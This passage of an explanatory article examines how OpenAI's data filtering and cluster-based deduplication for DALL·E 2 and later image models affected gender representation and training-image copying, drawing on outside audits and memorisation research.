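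Looser filters may have contributed to the suggestive pictures, since they let more sexualised images of women into the training data. No published test shows whether they did, or how much they changed the number of women. OpenAI had published a comparison of two GLIDE models that differed only in their filters, but it did not publish one for DALL·E 3.

### What outside audits found

Independent researchers have counted women and men in the output of OpenAI's models and found very different results. Naik and Nushi generated 50 pictures of people per prompt through DALL·E 2's API and paid people to label them. Almost none of the CEOs were women. Luccioni and colleagues generated pictures for 146 occupations and had a captioning model describe them. About 20% of the DALL·E 2 captions that mentioned a gender mentioned women, compared with 47% women in US labour statistics for those occupations.

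*Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) found 42% women in pictures from the same model. It used about 1,000 occupations, with two pictures for each, and assigned gender with face-analysis software. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) tested DALL·E 3 on 30 prompts, mostly occupations, with 50 pictures for each.

| Audit | Model | Result |
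|---|---|---|
| Naik and Nushi | DALL·E 2 | Almost 0% women for CEO |
| Luccioni and colleagues | DALL·E 2 | About 20% women across 146 occupations |
| Zhou and colleagues | DALL·E 2 | 42% women across about 1,000 occupations |
| Hammad and Sowah | DALL·E 3 | 78% women for CEO |

The samples behind the 20% and the 42% are far too large for chance to explain the difference. The choice of occupations may explain part of it. Zhou and colleagues included many specialised jobs, and DALL·E 2 drew more women than men in the group of jobs that require the most training. The prompt wording and labelling methods also differed.

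OpenAI may also have been changing the system between the audits. Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI altered their prompts or whether they were using the same model from one day to the next. Naik and Nushi's images showed almost no female CEOs, which suggests that the July 2022 technique did not apply to the API they used, or did little for that prompt. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which interfaces the technique covered.

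The filter probably accounts for little of the shortage of women in these audits. Luccioni and colleagues found a gap of 27 percentage points between DALL·E 2 and the labour statistics. Before any correction, the filter had shifted an even split between men and women by a little over two points. Guidance could have amplified the filter's effect for some occupations, but most of the gap more likely came from dataset bias.

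Hammad and Sowah found that DALL·E 3 generated more women than men for 28 of their 30 prompts. For the CEO prompt behind the 78% figure, the other three models in their comparison, two from Stability AI and one from Meta, generated between 98% and 100% men. But the DALL·E 3 results mainly reflect prompt rewriting, so they cannot show whether the looser filters worked. The API rewrote every prompt, even when the researchers asked it to leave the prompt alone. "A Doctor", for instance, became a detailed description of a South Asian woman in a clinic.

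An earlier study of DALL·E 3 at Charles Sturt University in Australia found that women made up only 29.7% of the medical professionals pictured. Hammad and Sowah, who cite the study, suspected that OpenAI had changed the system since then.

### OpenAI's newer image models

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced an image generator built into its chatbot model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator as far more capable than the DALL·E 3 series. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, OpenAI's tests found that its pictures of people were more diverse than DALL·E 3's and less skewed towards the groups shown by default, although biases remained. The tests compared whole systems, so they do not isolate the effect of data filtering.

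OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, gives much less detail about training data than the DALL·E 2 post did. It mentions safety classifiers that help reduce harmful or sensitive content, including explicit material, but doesn't give their thresholds, the share of images they removed or any effect on the representation of women. It contains no evaluation of gender bias. By November, when OpenAI released the next version, people were creating 4 billion images a week with its tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

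The Images 2.5 card does report tests of the safeguards that act on prompts and finished pictures. When prompts were written to produce forbidden sexual images, the system blocked 89.1% of the larger model's results, and 0.52% got through. Every test prompt was an attempt to break the rules, so these figures do not show how often the safeguards block harmless pictures, or whether they block more harmless pictures of women than of men.

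## How OpenAI removed duplicate images

OpenAI also removed duplicate images from the training data because internal predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images instead of making new ones, a problem called regurgitation. OpenAI wanted DALL·E 2 to create original images by default, not to stitch together pieces of existing ones. Copies could also raise legal questions about copyright and ownership, and about privacy if the training data included photographs of people.

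### Which images the model copied

To measure how often a trained model copied its training images, OpenAI prompted it with 50,000 captions from the training data and compared each result with the caption's original image. It sorted the pairs by visual similarity and inspected the closest matches by hand. Only a few hundred were true copies, a rate below 1%, but OpenAI wanted to reduce it to zero.

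Almost all the copied images were simple vector graphics, drawings made of plain lines and shapes. OpenAI thought they were easy to memorise because they contain so little information. They also had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the model might copy a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, and the data would also contain the same clock showing two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. A wider search confirmed that every copied image had similar-looking images in the data.

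A hundred versions of one clock count about a hundred times as much in training as a picture that appears once. Repetition also affects language models. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that models copied over 1% of their unprompted output word for word from the training data. After the researchers removed repeated passages, newly trained models produced memorised text a tenth as often.

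### Searching for duplicates in clusters

OpenAI planned to use a neural network to find groups of images that looked alike and keep one image from each group. The number of comparisons made this difficult. A dataset of N images contains about N²/2 pairs, or 125 quadrillion for 500 million images. OpenAI said its own dataset had hundreds of quadrillions of pairs.

That was technically feasible, but OpenAI found a method that took much less computation. It sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. With k clusters of equal size, the number of pairs falls to N²/(2k), so using 1,024 clusters cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 1,024. The search misses any duplicate pair split between clusters, but in a test on a small part of the data, it still found 85% of all duplicate pairs.

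The boundaries between clusters shift when they are based on a different random sample of images. OpenAI therefore clustered the data five times and compared each image with every image that shared a cluster with it in any round. This raised the share of duplicate pairs it found to 97%. Five rounds take up to five times as many comparisons as one, but still about 200 times fewer than comparing every pair of images. The saving would be smaller if the clusters differed in size.

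If each round independently missed 15% of the duplicate pairs, all five would miss only 0.15⁵, or about 0.008%. Together they found 97% and missed 3%, about 400 times as many, so some pairs must be much more likely than others to end up in different clusters. The figures would fit, for instance, if 6% of the pairs had an 87% chance of being separated in each round and the rest had a 10% chance. The pairs missed repeatedly are probably the less similar ones, such as a photograph and a heavily cropped version of it.

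For an image with dozens of near-copies, one missed pair makes little difference, because other pairs still connect it to the group. But the 97% figure measures only how well the clustering shortcut replaced a full search. Both methods would have missed two versions of a picture if the neural network did not recognise them as duplicates.

Other developers adopted the clustering approach. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3, cites OpenAI's post for its choice of the number of clusters and uses 16,000. HiDream.ai also used 16,000 clusters for the generator in *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) and removed about 20% of its candidate images.

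### The effect on quality

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of OpenAI's dataset, while the content filter had removed about 5%. The share varies with the data and with how similar two images must be to count as duplicates. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) removed 3–5% of a typical web-crawled subset as exact copies and about 8% more as near-duplicates.

OpenAI worried that losing so much data would harm the model, because many of the near-duplicates differed in meaningful ways. The clock drawings might lead a model to memorise one clock, but they might also help it learn to draw different times. To test this, OpenAI trained two models with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated one, and had people compare their pictures as in the GLIDE evaluations. The raters slightly preferred the model trained on the deduplicated dataset, though OpenAI didn't publish the size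 of the preference. OpenAI took the result as a sign that the redundant images had been hurting performance.

An overall preference cannot show whether the model became worse at drawing clocks. *MONET*, which presents an open dataset, describes a similar problem in its own deduplication. The software gave two bar charts made from the same template a similarity of 0.92, above the removal threshold of 0.75, although the charts had different titles and data. *MONET* considers such removals counterproductive because these images could help a model learn to draw text.

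### What zero copies in 50,000 pictures means

OpenAI then trained a model on the deduplicated data and repeated the test with the same number of training captions. It found no copies of the images paired with those captions. It also searched the entire training dataset for the nearest match to each of the 50,000 generated images, in case the model had copied a different image, and again found no copies.

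Finding no copies in a sample of 50,000 such prompts supports, at 95% confidence, a true rate below roughly 0.006%, or one in 17,000. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no copies only about 5% of the time. If "a few hundred" copies in the first test meant 300, the rate had been 0.6%, so deduplication reduced it at least a hundredfold.

The limit applies to one picture per caption, with captions chosen in the same way. Such a test could easily miss rare cases. If 10,000 captions out of 500 million always produced a copy, a random sample of 50,000 captions would include none of them more than a third of the time. OpenAI did not report a test that generated many pictures for each caption or focused on the images most at risk. It also did not say whether it tested the released version of DALL·E 2.

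The result also depends on what counts as a copy. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) re-examined three techniques for reducing copying in Stable Diffusion. By a benchmark's fixed similarity threshold, the techniques roughly halved the number of memorised images. Majhi and Bagchi instead compared each image's score with the scores of images the model had not memorised. By that standard, one technique eliminated two thirds of the detectable cases, another five sixths, and the third all of them. OpenAI checked the top matches by hand, which is better than relying on a threshold alone, but it could have missed a copy that its similarity measure ranked low.

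### Copying that deduplication does not prevent

Later experiments confirm that duplicates cause copying. In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) repeated 64 of the 50,000 tiny training photographs in CIFAR-10, a research dataset, between 2 and 800 times, then trained a model on the expanded set. A third of the pictures it generated were copies of those 64.

Removing duplicates from existing datasets has reduced memorisation by varying amounts. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that removing 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retraining the model cut the number of training images it reproduced from 1,280 to 986. The researchers expected a larger benefit for models trained on larger datasets. The Stable Diffusion 3 developers did find a larger benefit. A model trained after they removed both exact and near-duplicates produced a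 fifth as many potentially memorised images as one trained after they removed only exact duplicates.

That is a large reduction, but some copying remained. The Stable Diffusion 3 test was also harsher than OpenAI's, because it focused on the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures for each caption. The two results are compatible, because a model can copy almost nothing in response to typical captions and still copy some images when researchers test the cases where copying is most likely.

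Models trained on small datasets can copy their training images even when no images are deliberately repeated. Majhi and Bagchi trained small models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and generated 500 pictures with each. The model trained on 200 images produced 401 copies, while the models trained on 1,000 images produced at most 6 and the one trained on 2,000 produced none. Training on 1,000 images for three times as long raised the count to 24. DALL·E 2's training set of hundreds of millions of images gave it some protection, although it was also a far larger model than these.

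*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on artificial strings of symbols. Even when every training string was unique, the models began to copy strings made of common parts earlier than others. The researchers concluded that removing duplicates gives no meaningful guarantee of privacy. Most of their evidence comes from these strings, but they report the same tendency in models trained on images.

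A model can also retain information about a training image that never appears in its output. In another experiment, López Amado and colleagues added images to a training set of 10,000, with 1 to 32 copies of each, and then generated 100,000 pictures. An added image appeared in the output only if the training set contained about eight or more copies of it. The researchers also gave the model each added image and measured how strongly the model preserved it while repeatedly removing noise. This test flagged many images that had never appeared in the output, from 22% of those from one collection of ordinary photographs to 88% of a set of coloured digits that looked least like the other data. It would wrongly flag only about 5% of images that the model had not trained on.

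Here the unusual images left the strongest traces, which seems to contradict the finding about prototypical strings because the two teams measured different things. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues counted copies in the output, while López Amado and colleagues found that an unusual image can stay in a model even if it's too rare for the model to generate. Counting copies in the output, as OpenAI did, would miss this second kind of memorisation.

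Partial copying may matter more to the people in the pictures. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.4 sometimes reproduced the background, product or human model from an online shop's photograph. This could happen when the prompt described an ordinary product and named nobody. Newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, still did this, but less.

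Many of these shops paste different designs onto the same photograph, so the web contains many pictures of one person in one pose wearing different shirts. Yarkoni and colleagues found that duplicate-detection systems had not flagged many of these variants. They resemble OpenAI's clock images, except that the repeated part may be somebody's face. OpenAI searched for whole images that looked alike, so its test could have missed a picture that combined a copied person with a new shirt and background. Such a picture would also go against OpenAI's aim of not stitching together pieces of existing images.

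Some researchers try to prevent copying while the model generates a picture. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, steer the picture away from a memorised original and towards a different one that still fits the prompt. They report that this works against both full and partial copies.

### Whether deduplication changes who is represented

Removing a quarter of a dataset can also change its gender balance. If websites repost pictures of men more often than pictures of women, deduplication removes more pictures of men, and the reverse is equally possible. The developer's choice of which image to keep from each group of duplicates also affects the balance if the group includes different people.

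Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FairDeDup*, using CLIP-style models and the LAION-400M dataset. They trained one model on all the images still available and another on the half left after removing duplicates with SemDeDup, a standard method. SemDeDup goes further than OpenAI's method by also treating different photographs with nearly the same content as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the image furthest from the centre of its cluster.

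For a third model, the researchers changed only the rule for choosing which image to keep. Their method, FairDeDup, uses written descriptions of 110 combinations of characteristics such as gender, age and skin tone. It tracks how well the images kept so far in a cluster match each description, then keeps the image that best matches the least represented description.

The researchers tested how well each model recognised 52 categories of people, mostly occupations, and compared its success rates for people who looked masculine and people who looked feminine. They also had the models search a collection of faces with prompts such as "a photo of a smart person", and measured how far the favoured gender's share of the top 1,000 results exceeded its share of the collection.

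| Measure | All data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gender gap in recognition (percentage points) | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Largest gap in any category (percentage points) | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Excess of the favoured gender in search results | 13% | 17% | 13% |
| Accuracy on a standard image test (ImageNet, top five guesses) | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Standard deduplication widened every gender gap in the table but barely affected general accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the wider gaps. FairDeDup removed much of this increase, but its effects on age were mixed, and some of the smaller differences could be chance variation between training runs.

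Slyman and colleagues also measured the change in the data itself, using a smaller collection with human labels for perceived gender. The share of people who did not look masculine was 32.9% before deduplication, 31.9% after SemDeDup and 32.3% after FairDeDup. With SemDeDup, their number relative to masculine-looking people fell by about 4.5%. That is roughly half the relative loss of women that OpenAI's caption counts suggest for its content filter, even though SemDeDup removed half the images.

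These results do not show that deduplication made DALL·E 2 draw fewer women, because OpenAI removed a smaller share of its data, looked for closer matches and trained an image generator. OpenAI could easily have repeated its caption count before and after deduplication, but it published no such count. It also did not say whether the reweighting accounted for the removed duplicates.
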